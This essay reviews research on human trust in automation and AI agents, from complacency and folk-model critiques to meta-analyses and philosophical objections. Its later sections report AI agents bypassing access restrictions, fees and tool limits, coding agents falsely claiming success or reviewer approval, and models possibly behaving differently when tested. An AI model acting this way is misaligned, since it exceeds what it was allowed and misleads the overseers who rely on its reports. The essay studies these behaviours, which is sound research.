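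This result seems to count against the importance of trust, but the design may understate trust's influence because everyone had to use the aid for a while before choosing whether to have it. That excludes people who distrust a system so much that they never try it, for whom trust may matter most. Patton acknowledges this, giving the example of a self-driving feature that its owner never turns on. By contrast, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) studied an aid that was always present and found that trust affected how much people relied on it, while self-confidence did not. Patton's explanation is that choosing whether to have an aid differs from choosing whether to heed one that is already there. That seems plausible, because once the advice is on the screen, the main question left is whether to believe it, which is closer to trust. Even the best predictor in Patton's third experiment left about 90%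 of the variation in use unexplained, so self-confidence has not taken over the central role that trust may have lost.

### Attention and missed failures

People who rely too much on automation often fail to monitor it. This is usually called *complacency*, which suggests that they were too comfortable with the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue instead that attention is central, and that people with several tasks may miss an automated system's failures because of how they divide their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey link this to *automation bias*, in which people follow an aid's advice instead of checking for themselves, and treat the two as overlapping results of the same processes.

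An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An operator has a manual task that needs her constantly and, beside it, an automatic pump that very rarely fails. She glances at the pump every ten minutes. If it fails for two minutes at a random moment, she has a 2 in 10 chance of glancing at it during that time, so she will miss four failures out of five. If the manual task gets busier and she can look only every twenty minutes, she will miss nine out of ten, even though her opinion of the pump has not changed.

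She presumably checks every ten minutes because she knows the pump hardly ever fails. If she distrusted it, she might check every four minutes and catch half the failures. So trust and workload can both affect how often she looks. The attention account competes with the trust account only if trust makes no difference to where people look, or if workload changes where they look only by first changing their trust.

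Two of the studies that Patton reviews show that a higher workload can draw people's attention away from a machine even when their trust in it has not risen. Zhang and Yang (2017) found that people spent less time looking at an automated task when their workload rose, although their trust stayed the same. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people looked less as workload rose even though their trust fell, which should have made them look more.

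There is weaker evidence that trust also directs attention. Patton found four correlations between trust and monitoring, with an average of −0.14. One was positive, and it came from a study in which people had to click to get more information. Without that study, the average is −0.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that people monitor automation less when they trust it. But the three remaining correlations come from only two groups, one of 35 people and one of six.

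Trust is probably one of several things that govern attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's model is consistent with this view, since it treats complacency as depending on the person, the situation and the automation together. If trust is only one influence, a missed failure is poor evidence of overtrust. An operator who misses a fault because she is overloaded may already know that the machine is unreliable, and warning her to trust it less won't give her more time to check it.

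Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, goes further and dismisses complacency as "nonsense", citing a paper by Moray and Inagaki (2000). That is too strong if complacency only means looking less often than the risks justify. But to show that someone was complacent in this sense, we have to work out how often they should have looked, given their other tasks. The operator who checks her pump every ten minutes will miss most of its failures, but she may still be dividing her time as well as anyone could.

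### Whether trust explains anything

Dekker's objection to the concept of complacency comes from a broader criticism of the vocabulary of human factors. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that the field relies on *folk models*, everyday ideas about the mind that are treated as scientific ones. Complacency was their main example, and their critics understood the argument to apply also to trust, mental workload and *situation awareness* (a person's grasp of what is going on around them).

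Dekker and Hollnagel made three criticisms of folk models. The first is that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. SKYbrary, a reference site on aviation safety, gives examples of writers who have equated complacency with overconfidence and with self-satisfaction. Saying that a pilot was overconfident explains very little about why the pilot didn't check an instrument. The second is that nothing could prove a folk model wrong. The third is that its terms are so loose that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

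Dekker later borrowed an illustration of circular reasoning from the psychologist John Flach, in which a pilot is said to have lost situation awareness because of complacency, and the evidence of complacency is that the pilot lost situation awareness. Dekker's worry is partly about justice. In one criminal case, investigators inferred from an accident that killed two people that an operator had "lost situation awareness", and the prosecution used that label to argue that the operator was negligent.

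Explanations based on trust can be circular in the same way. Saying that the Royal Majesty's officers kept following the GPS because they overtrusted it explains nothing if the only evidence of overtrust is that they kept following it. The NTSB also had the officers' testimony. Testimony given after a grounding is weak evidence of what someone thought before it, but it does add some evidence beyond the course they steered.

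Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied with a defence of the concepts of trust, workload and situation awareness. They were also defending their own work, because Dekker and Woods (2002) had dismissed the three researchers' 2000 framework for designing automation as "abracadabra". They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three states by observing behaviour, recording physiology and asking people. They also argued that these states are distinct from performance and that evidence can count against claims about them.

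The reply is mostly right about trust. Researchers have broken trust into parts, such as Lee and Moray's performance, process and purpose. Evidence can also contradict claims about trust. For example, trust dropped out of the regression in Patton's third experiment, which counts against the claim that trust drives the choice to use an aid.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring trust separately from use. They can ask people how far they think the system will help them, record what those people do, and see whether the two agree. A better test is to change something and see whether both trust and use change. Patton reports that Bowden and colleagues (2021) changed how reliable people thought an aid was without changing its actual reliability, and that trust and dependence rose or fell together. The aid's behaviour can't explain this. The new belief may still have changed trust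 and use separately, without trust causing the use, but further experiments could answer that question.

Separate measurement is easy to get wrong, though. If a questionnaire asks whether people *would use* the system, it records their intentions, so it is unsurprising when these match what they do. If people answer it after making their choice, as in Patton's study, the choice may have shaped their answers. The reply's list of methods also includes behaviour. A review by Kohn and colleagues (2021), which Patton cites, found more than 30 ways of measuring trust, and some researchers measure it by compliance and reliance. A researcher who measures trust by reliance and then explains reliance by trust makes the same circular argument as Flach's investigator. Patton runs a similar risk in suggesting that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because anyone who adopts that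 measure can't use the same data to show that trust reduces monitoring.

Patton's results are hard to reconcile with Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal to concentrate on performance. In the second experiment, how well people did by hand was unrelated to whether they used the aid. In the third, how well they *thought* they could do was among the best predictors of use, and someone who recorded only performance would have missed it. The two criticisms of trust also can't be merged, because Patton thinks researchers have neglected self-confidence, which is as much an inferred state of mind as trust. Dekker and Hollnagel would presumably have to treat it with the same suspicion.

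Their objection has more force against accident reports than against experiments. After an accident, investigators usually have no earlier rating of anyone's trust, and "overtrust" may be only a name for the gap between what the crew did and what, in hindsight, it should have done. On the Royal Majesty, the faint chirp, the alarm that could not go off and the plots taken from the same receiver explain more than "overtrust" does, and they give a designer specific things to change.

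## The argument that trust matters more as systems become more autonomous

The aids in Patton's experiments only gave advice about trucks and ships that people could see for themselves. Many researchers expect trust to count for more when a machine plans and acts on its own, because people then see less of what it does. Their argument has three steps:

1. Trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand or watch a system.
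2. More complex and more autonomous systems are harder to understand and watch.
3. So trust will matter more for those systems.

### Who makes the argument

The argument begins with Lee and See's claim that trust takes the place of supervision, which they drew mostly from research on organisations. Companies were replacing fixed hierarchies with self-directed groups, so individual workers had more to decide, and Lee and See thought automation was growing more complex in a similar way.

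That is a reason to expect trust to matter for complicated machines, but not specifically for autonomous ones. Lee and See were more reserved about autonomy, reporting only that "some argue" trust will become more important as people come to think of computers as software agents instead of tools. The papers they cited for this date from 1997 to 2000, so the idea is much older than today's AI agents.

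In *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (2016), Schaefer, Chen and colleagues wrote that trust was increasingly important because people and machines would need to work as teams. They collected studies of existing automation as a foundation for future autonomous systems. Chiou and Lee argued in *Trusting Automation* (2021) that as automation becomes more capable, researchers need to study more than whether a person's trust matches the machine's reliability, because the person and the machine increasingly respond to each other.

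Glikson and Woolley (2020) argued that people's trust develops differently for robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and AI embedded invisibly in other software. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, cites them for the claim that trust directly influences whether people accept information from AI, follow its suggestions and benefit from it. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* organises the research around five challenges that AI creates or makes worse. *Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality?* links trust to autonomy most directly. It describes deciding which AI to trust as critical "because such systems carry out tasks autonomously" and influence people's decisions.

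Some of these claims are stronger than the evidence for them. Bach, Khan and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, call trust a proven key to adoption. But their review of 23 empirical studies examines how researchers define and measure trust and what influences it. It doesn't itself test whether trust leads people to adopt AI systems.

For the second step, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) compares AI with earlier technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. People had to learn to operate those machines, but the output was predictable and the operator stayed in control. AI systems increasingly make decisions themselves, by methods that people can't inspect, and Li and colleagues think this will "challenge conventional oversight". Yu adds that AI can adapt and learn, so it may not behave the same way twice, which exposes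 its users to risk.

### Autonomy, complexity and other ways to check

Complexity and autonomy often don't go together, although the second step of the argument treats them as if they did. A thermostat runs a heating system for years without anyone's approval, yet its owner can learn in a minute what it will do. A program that marks possible tumours on a scan takes no action, but even its developers may be unable to explain why it marked one spot and did not mark another. Complexity makes a system harder to understand, while autonomy makes it harder to monitor because it removes the moments when a person would have checked it.

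AI agents tend to have both properties. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent takes 40 steps to arrange a conference and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so roughly one conference in three will contain a mistake. An organiser who approves every step might catch the mistakes, but at a minute a step that takes 40 minutes, and she might almost as well make the bookings herself. If she looks only at the finished plan, she has to trust that the agent got the 40 steps right.

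She may not need to rely on trust, however. She could read the confirmations from the hotel and the caterer, which might take five minutes and would reveal most of the mistakes she cares about. Similarly, a programmer can test code that an agent has written without following how the agent wrote it. The argument therefore also needs the premise, which its proponents seldom state, that tests, logs, outside inspections and similar checks don't replace trust.

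Often they do take it over, at least in part. Hardly anyone who uses a lift understands its brakes or has watched them being tested. People use lifts anyway because someone else has inspected them. A defender of the argument could reply that the passenger's trust has only moved from the lift to the inspector, and Lee and See describe something like this. They say that people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's training and regulation, and that trust in institutions can rest on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules.

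The reply is fair, but it changes the conclusion. If trust in the inspector is what matters, people's opinion of the machine may explain little about who uses it. In that case, someone who wants people to use AI agents well should spend more effort on inspecting the agents and less on users' impressions of them.

Institutional checks have weaknesses too. Lee and See cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) in which removing a binding contract substantially reduced people's trust in each other. They also warn that rules can raise expectations in normal operation and then do harm in abnormal conditions. An agent that has passed every test for booking travel may encounter an airline shutdown or a closed border that no test included. The traveller then has little except their own opinion of the agent to help them decide whether to rely on it.

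Another limit of logs is their size. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches the AI company made through records of its model Claude at work. The first covered about 141,000 records and missed some that mattered. The second covered about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out. Nobody could read that many, so anyone who relies on the search relies on one machine to check another. Anthropic also arranged an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

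As Yu points out, employees don't always choose to use AI at work, and it is an open question whether trust has the same benefits when their employer makes the decision and they have little control over it.

With the missing premise added, the argument is strongest when results are slow or hard to check, nobody else has tested the system for the job, and people are free to refuse it. Much work with AI agents meets these conditions. But how easy a result is to check depends on the task as much as on the agent's autonomy. If an agent works alone for an hour to solve a sudoku, anyone can check the solution in a minute.

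The conclusion that trust will "matter more" is also ambiguous. It could mean that trust explains more of why some people use a system and others don't, or that mistakes in trust do more harm. Wrongly trusting a spelling checker leaves a typo in a letter, but wrongly trusting an agent with the company's bank account may lose the money. Mistakes about the agent would do more harm even if trust explained no more of people's use of agents than of their use of spelling checkers. The three steps support the claim about who uses a system, but the urgency in this literature probably comes more from the harm that mistakes can do.

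### What the meta-analyses measured

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, seem like a natural way to find out whether trust matters more for autonomous systems. There are meta-analyses by Schaefer and colleagues, by Yu, by Li and colleagues, and by Kaplan and colleagues, who first published *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They differ most in what they treat as the outcome.

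| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Schaefer and colleagues | 30 studies with 164 pairwise effects; 16 studies with 63 correlations | Trust in automation |
| *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* | 65 articles | Trust in AI |
| Yu | 120 studies in 104 articles, with 592 effects | Mostly trust in AI; a few effects of trust on other things |
| Li and colleagues | 136 studies in 61 publications, with 287 effects and over 119,000 people | Acceptance of AI, combining attitudes and behaviour |

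Schaefer and colleagues studied what raises or lowers trust. When they compared two groups or conditions, trust differed by an average of 0.48 standard deviations (*g* = 0.48). If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more trusting group trusts the system more than about 68% of the other group do. The average correlation was 0.34, so a typical factor accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. Features of the automation correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than features of the person did (0.16), but their effects were almost equal in the group comparisons (0.53 and 0.49). There were too few studies to estimate the effect of the environment.

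The correlation of 0.34 is between trust and its possible causes, not between trust and use. If all these studies are right, we know a good deal about how to raise someone's trust in a machine, but not yet whether that person will then use it more.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The predictors included the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism, meaning how human it seems. Some predictors had no bearing on how well the AI performs. The paper suggests that designers could use the findings to "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". A company could presumably win more trust for a chatbot by giving it a warm voice, without correcting any of its errors, and users would then be likely to trust it too much.

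Yu found even larger influences from outside the machine. People's trust in AI correlated at 0.65 with their attitude to technology in general and at 0.57 with whether people important to them thought they should use AI, compared with 0.24 for the AI's performance. (Yu corrected these averages for measurement error, a correction that tends to make correlations larger.) The task's complexity and uncertainty had almost no correlation with trust (0.04 and 0.00). These results are consistent with the argument's prediction that trust will guide use more when things are complex, because people could trust a system no more on a hard task than on an easy one and still depend on that trust more heavily.

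Of the four, only Yu's separates trust from the behaviour that is supposed to follow from it. Trust as an attitude correlated at 0.40 with people's intentions and at 0.26 with their behaviour, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation with behaviour also varies widely between settings, and Yu estimates that its true value lies between −0.09 and 0.61 in 80% of them. "Behaviour" here includes both following an AI's advice and how people watch or monitor it.

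Factors that improve people's opinion of a system may also have less effect on their behaviour. The AI's performance correlated at 0.28 with trust measured as an attitude but only at 0.14 with trust measured as behaviour. This difference is suggestive at best, because Yu's formal test found no significant effect of how researchers measured trust. The correlation between performance and trust did depend on study design. It was 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments, so surveys may overstate how reliably improving a system increases trust.

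Li and colleagues come closest to the subject of autonomy, because they ask whether people accept AI as a tool or as an agent. They found a small overall reluctance to accept AI in place of a person, which has been shrinking. They name capability, role, scope of expertise and anthropomorphism among the features that influence acceptance. But their measure of acceptance combines favourable beliefs about an AI's reliability, comfort with relying on it, and the decision to use it, so it can't show whether the comfort leads to the decision. They also compare six other recent meta-analyses, the largest with 943 effects from 327 studies, and none of the six has trust among its main explanatory variables.

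A direct test of the argument would compare the correlation between trust and use across systems with different degrees of autonomy. If the correlation were 0.2 for systems that only advise and 0.5 for systems that act alone, with similar users and tasks, that would be good evidence for step 3. None of the four meta-analyses makes this comparison. Yu's search for studies also ended in April 2023, before there was much research on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), let alone on agents built from it.

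There is even less evidence for the further claim, made by some authors, that what leads people to use AI also makes their use of it effective. Yu found only two articles with usable figures on trust and task performance, and their average correlation was −0.38, meaning that people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people designed meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more followed more of its wrong predictions. Leichtmann and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a classification task. Two articles can't establish a general rule, and Yu also mentions a study by Kong and colleagues (2023) in which trust in AI was associated with better performance at work. But the two articles make it hard to treat greater use as a benefit in itself.

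### How autonomy changes the grounds for trust

People can base their trust in a machine on what it does (its performance), how it works (its process) or why its designers built it (its purpose). Autonomy makes each of these harder to judge, for different reasons.

**Performance.** A pump controller does the same job on every shift, so a month of good work is a fair guide to the next month. An agent might book flights on Monday and reconcile the accounts on Tuesday, and doing well with the flights is little evidence that it will do well with the accounts. The user may also have to wait a long time to find out how the agent did. A badly run pump spills milk within minutes, but a miscategorized payment may go unnoticed until the annual audit. In Lee and See's feedback loop, people correct their trust by seeing results, so late or missing results leave mistaken trust in place for longer.

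**Process.** The pump operator can learn the controller's method once and use that knowledge for years. An agent chooses its steps afresh for each task, so its user would have to examine the method every time. Lee and See noted that people who lack this knowledge rely on inference, for example by taking a good result as evidence of a sound method. The inference is fairly safe for a controller that can only open and close a valve, but an agent that can search, write programs, fill in forms and spend money has many more ways to reach a good result by a bad method.

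**Purpose.** It is easy to tell whether someone is using a milk pump as its designers intended. A general-purpose agent accepts almost any instruction, so knowing what it is for gives users much less guidance. Its developers' intentions still matter, but the developers can't list in advance everything the agent will do.

It is still unclear whether people will rely more or less on trust as systems become more autonomous. Someone with less evidence that an agent is trustworthy might rely on a vague impression of it, as the argument predicts, or might demand proof of what it did.

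### Cautions about the comparison with people

The word *trust* comes from relationships between people, and Lee and See thought researchers should be careful about applying it to machines. Their main reason was that trust between people centres on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, while automation has no intentions beyond those of its designers. Writing in 2004, they added that automation did not show "truly autonomous behavior".

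Part of that statement is now out of date, because AI agents choose their own steps. That doesn't mean they have intentions in the way people do, but how people see them may affect trust regardless. Li and colleagues cite Vanneste and Puranam (2024), who found that people who see AI as an agent are more averse to being betrayed by it and hold it to a higher standard of trust. A user who feels betrayed by an agent may stop using it after an error they would have forgiven in a calculator.

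Lee and See's other concern was that trust between people runs in both directions, and that automation lacks this. Two colleagues each know that the other is watching, and each may behave well partly to be trusted. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) tested what difference this makes, using a simulated pasteurisation plant where people could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller. Others thought they were handing it to another operator, but it was the same controller. Those who believed they had a human partner were more likely to delegate if they thought they themselves seemed untrustworthy. How trustworthy people thought they seemed had no such influence when they knew they were dealing with a machine.

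One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but feel fully responsible when they use a machine. If so, an AI agent that writes like a colleague might make its user feel less responsible for the outcome, though that experiment didn't include any agent like this.

Lee and See also describe a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues (2002) in which people repeatedly played a game where each player could cooperate with or exploit the other. One brain region became active after cooperation with either a person or a computer, and another only after cooperation with a person. People's reactions to cooperative machines evidently overlap only partly with their reactions to each other.

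Lee and See also compared people who start work with an unfamiliar machine to temporary teams, whose members have to trust each other immediately. The problem can recur with AI agents, because a developer may replace the underlying model while leaving the name and the screen unchanged. A user's six months of experience with the agent would then have been with a different model.

Lee and See were careful when they extended the idea of trust from people to automation. Extending it again, from pump controllers and autopilots to AI agents that choose their own methods, requires the same care.

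### Completing a task and respecting limits

People seem to base their trust in AI mainly on what they think it can do. Yu found that trust correlated at 0.70 with an AI's perceived ability, but only at 0.27 with its perceived benevolence and 0.20 with its perceived integrity (whether it keeps to principles the user accepts). This was probably sensible for most of the AI in those studies, because a program that only recommends a film or classifies an image has few chances to break a rule.

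An agent has more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and in the company's own work:

- It used a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
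- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents in its September assessment. In those incidents, it had found a more dangerous version of the same problem, which it called "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

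An agent that gets around a fee to reach some data may well complete its task while failing to respect a limit. The person who asked for the data and received it would have no reason to complain and might trust the agent more the next time. In Lee and See's terms, the agent's performance looks good but its process is bad, so the usual inference from a good result to a sound method is wrong here.

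If two agents each attempt 100 tasks, one might complete 90 and stop at every restriction it meets, while the other completes the same 90 plus 6 more by getting around a restriction. A user who sees only which tasks are finished will score them at 90 and 96, and will prefer the second agent because of the six tasks it should not have completed that way. Seeing more tasks will only make the user more confident in the wrong choice. To notice the problem, someone has to look at the steps the agent took, or hear from the owner of a website whose restriction it bypassed.

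Older automation rarely posed this problem because it was physically limited in what it could do. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could steer the ship onto a shoal, but it could not take actions unrelated to steering, such as submitting a form. People deciding how far to trust an agent have to judge both whether it will finish the job and what it will do when something is in the way, and it may be trustworthy in one respect but not the other.

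Anthropic's report is evidence about whether agents are trustworthy, and it wasn't designed to measure how much people trust them. A few clear cases are enough to show that an agent can finish a task without respecting limits. But because the report is a collection of examples from a single developer, it can't show how often agents behave this way.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. A model without access can't submit a real form, so the people running the tests no longer need to trust it not to. Ordinary users can't always cut off access, since an agent has to reach the airline's website to book a flight.

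## Objections to making trust the central question for AI

Lee and See urged care in comparing machines with people, but they still treated trust as central to the subject. Others think it should not be central for AI systems. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI system. Other critics accept that people can, but think that researchers are asking too narrow a question, or that the user is the wrong person to judge.

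### Whether people can trust an AI system at all

"We can still rely where we no longer trust," the philosopher Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier's example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. People may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but that isn't trust. Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their good will, from merely relying on their habits, fears or self-interest.

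The difference shows when something goes wrong. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they couldn't have said that he had let them down, let alone betrayed them. (Baier's reliance is a way of depending on someone, whereas Lee and See's is the behaviour of using a system, so it is safer to call Baier's *mere reliance*.)

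*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applied this distinction to AI, criticising a European Commission expert group's proposal that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. All three require the person trusting to be confident that the other party will do something, believe them competent, and be vulnerable if they fail. The *rational* account requires nothing more and treats trust as a prediction. The *affective* account adds that the other party acts from good will and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The *normative* account adds that they are committed to doing what they ought to do, and that others can rightly blame them if they don't.

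Ryan argues that an AI system meets only the rational account of trust, because it feels nothing and can't bear moral responsibility, and that this account doesn't describe trust at all. Suppose a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal action. They can predict that he will keep treating them well and plan around it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. By the same reasoning, predicting what a machine will do isn't trusting it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* comes to the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

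Ryan's practical worry is that calling a self-driving car "trustworthy" makes it easier for the manufacturer to avoid blame. If the car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, Ryan argues, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to plead that the car was autonomous. Ryan has no objection to trusting the manufacturer.

Researchers can reply that they use the word "trust" in a less demanding sense. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and their definition doesn't require the agent to have good will. People plainly have such attitudes to machines, and Ryan's argument gives no reason to doubt that these attitudes affect which machines people use. The attitudes also involve more than calculation, since Lee and See think that feeling matters most. For example, an operator can feel uneasy about a pump controller without supposing that it has motives.

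People also bring social expectations to machines, whether or not they should. The aversion to betrayal that Vanneste and Puranam found is one example. Ryan would call this *misplaced trust*, and gives the same answer to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who suggests that machines can attract a kind of "quasi trust" by seeming like social beings. But explaining why people follow a chatbot's bad advice requires studying misplaced trust as much as any other kind. Lewandowsky and colleagues' pasteurisation experiment showed, however, that people's social response to machines is only partial.

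I think most readers would agree that this reply succeeds as a defence of the research, but it gives up quite a lot. Under the thinner definition, the central claim is that people tend to use machines they expect to help them. That is much less surprising than a claim about trust in the full sense, and the interesting questions are how strong the tendency is and when it fails. Findings about loyalty or betrayal between people don't carry over to machines without new evidence. How much users trust an agent also doesn't settle who should answer for its mistakes.

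Researchers on AI agents could also use an idea from Baier's paper without deciding whether machines have good will. Baier analyses trust as *entrusting*, in which one person leaves something they value in another's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly he meant it. The agents that got around access restrictions in Anthropic's tests went wrong in a similar way, because they took on more than anyone had entrusted to them. For a user about to delegate a task, asking what they are putting in the agent's power and how much discretion it has is more useful than asking whether they trust it.

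### When there is no right answer to match

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions, there is nothing definite for calibrated trust to match. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is. The hiker takes that path, but it has no trees for shelter. The storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

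Suppose the tool identifies the shorter path 95 times in 100 and the hiker trusts it to exactly that degree. It correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, and the hiker takes it. By the usual standards everything went well, since the hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated and the recommendation was right. But we still don't know whether taking the left path was a good decision, or whether the hiker should have been choosing a path at all rather than waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker.

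The argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, someone can list what might happen and what would follow from it. Decision theorists call this risk if the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity if they are unknown but could be found out, as with a bent coin that one could toss a thousand times. In a *large-world* problem, such as choosing a career, nobody can complete the list, because some of the information can't be had or keeps changing. Benk and Sokol point out that Leonard Savage, whose work is a foundation of expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

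Some critics think calibration relies on assumptions that hold only in small worlds, such as the assumption that there is a known right answer. Anyone can measure which of two paths is shorter, but nobody can find out whether a hiker who took one path would have been hurt on the other in the same storm.

It also assumes a stable standard, although an AI system may change what its user wants. A student might ask a chatbot for career advice and come away caring more about salary. The advice may then score well by the student's new preferences and poorly by the old ones, and it isn't obvious which a researcher should use.

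Finally, calibration assumes that the only thing left to decide is whether to accept the recommendation. Benk and Sokol distinguish choosing a path from two earlier steps, which are choosing how to decide and choosing which goals and options to consider. Handing the choice to a tool is only one way to decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit listed others in 1999, such as following a rule or taking a small step and then reassessing. The hiker might have had a rule against exposed paths in storms, or walked a few minutes up each path to look for shelter.

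Experimenters who study trust need a right answer to score whether people relied on an aid appropriately, so they choose tasks that have one. In Patton's experiments, for example, exactly one ship was hostile. Benk and Sokol think that many researchers studying richer problems reduce them to small-world versions for the same reason, without saying so. If so, even very consistent results from such studies might not apply to someone who asks an AI system whether to change jobs.

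A defender of Lee and See can reasonably reply that the hiker's trust wasn't well calibrated after all. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals and want it to be specific to a function. The tool deserved trust about distance but not about safety. "The left path is shorter" was correct, but "take the left path" was correct only if distance was all that mattered. On this view, the hiker made the ordinary mistake of trusting the tool too broadly.

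That explains the accident better than Benk and Sokol allow, but it doesn't fully answer their objection. To trust the tool only about distance, the hiker has to realise that shelter matters and that the tool has left it out. Working out what matters is the part of the decision that Benk and Sokol say calibration ignores.

Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that researchers need better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) use statistical decision theory to define good reliance. They give each outcome a value, update beliefs by Bayes' rule, and compare what people do with the best possible policy. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when somebody has already settled the problem. That seems right, but most real decisions are partly settled. Even if there is no right answer to whether a conference is worth holding, an agent that arranges conferences will do a lot of work on questions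 that do have right answers, such as whether a hotel has 80 free rooms in May.

Benk and Sokol say that trust still matters and that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They object to calibration only as a general-purpose approach. They also admit that their alternative, judging a decision by how well the person reached it, goes against a strong habit of judging by results. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and it gives no evidence yet that people decide better when an AI system helps them think through their goals and options.

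### Outside evidence in place of users' trust

Even for a task with a clear right answer, a user may be badly placed to judge an agent. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent had to update a set of tests, deleted a test that it had failed to convert, and then announced that the tests were converted. In about another 2%, agents evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. (Some sessions may have involved both.)

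If every session has the same 2% chance of a serious misrepresentation, a programmer who works through 50 sessions has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of encountering none. Programmers who do encounter one may not notice, because a false report of success looks like a true one.

Rare disasters are even harder to judge from experience. Suppose that an agent does something ruinous once in 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing no disaster. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a user would need to see about 30,000 tasks without a disaster, and hardly any individual will ever see that many. So perhaps confidence in an agent should come from people who can test it systematically and see the developer's records, and users' impressions should count for little.

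METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far such evidence can go. Part of the report assesses *misalignment*, meaning that a model has aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It also listed several ways it might be wrong. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and so behave differently in them.

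Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

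No user could have discovered that last point, however long they had worked with the model. The review also separated a conclusion from the reasons for it. This matters because if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reason will stop holding as models become more capable. It is also hard to tell when that has happened. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks.

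The review has other limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it, although it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. The review was also about catastrophe, so it doesn't help a traveller judge whether an agent will book the right flight, because an agent could pose almost no risk of catastrophe and still get one booking in three wrong.

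More access doesn't remove all of these problems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. It also shared extensive private data for METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI systems that do AI research themselves. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

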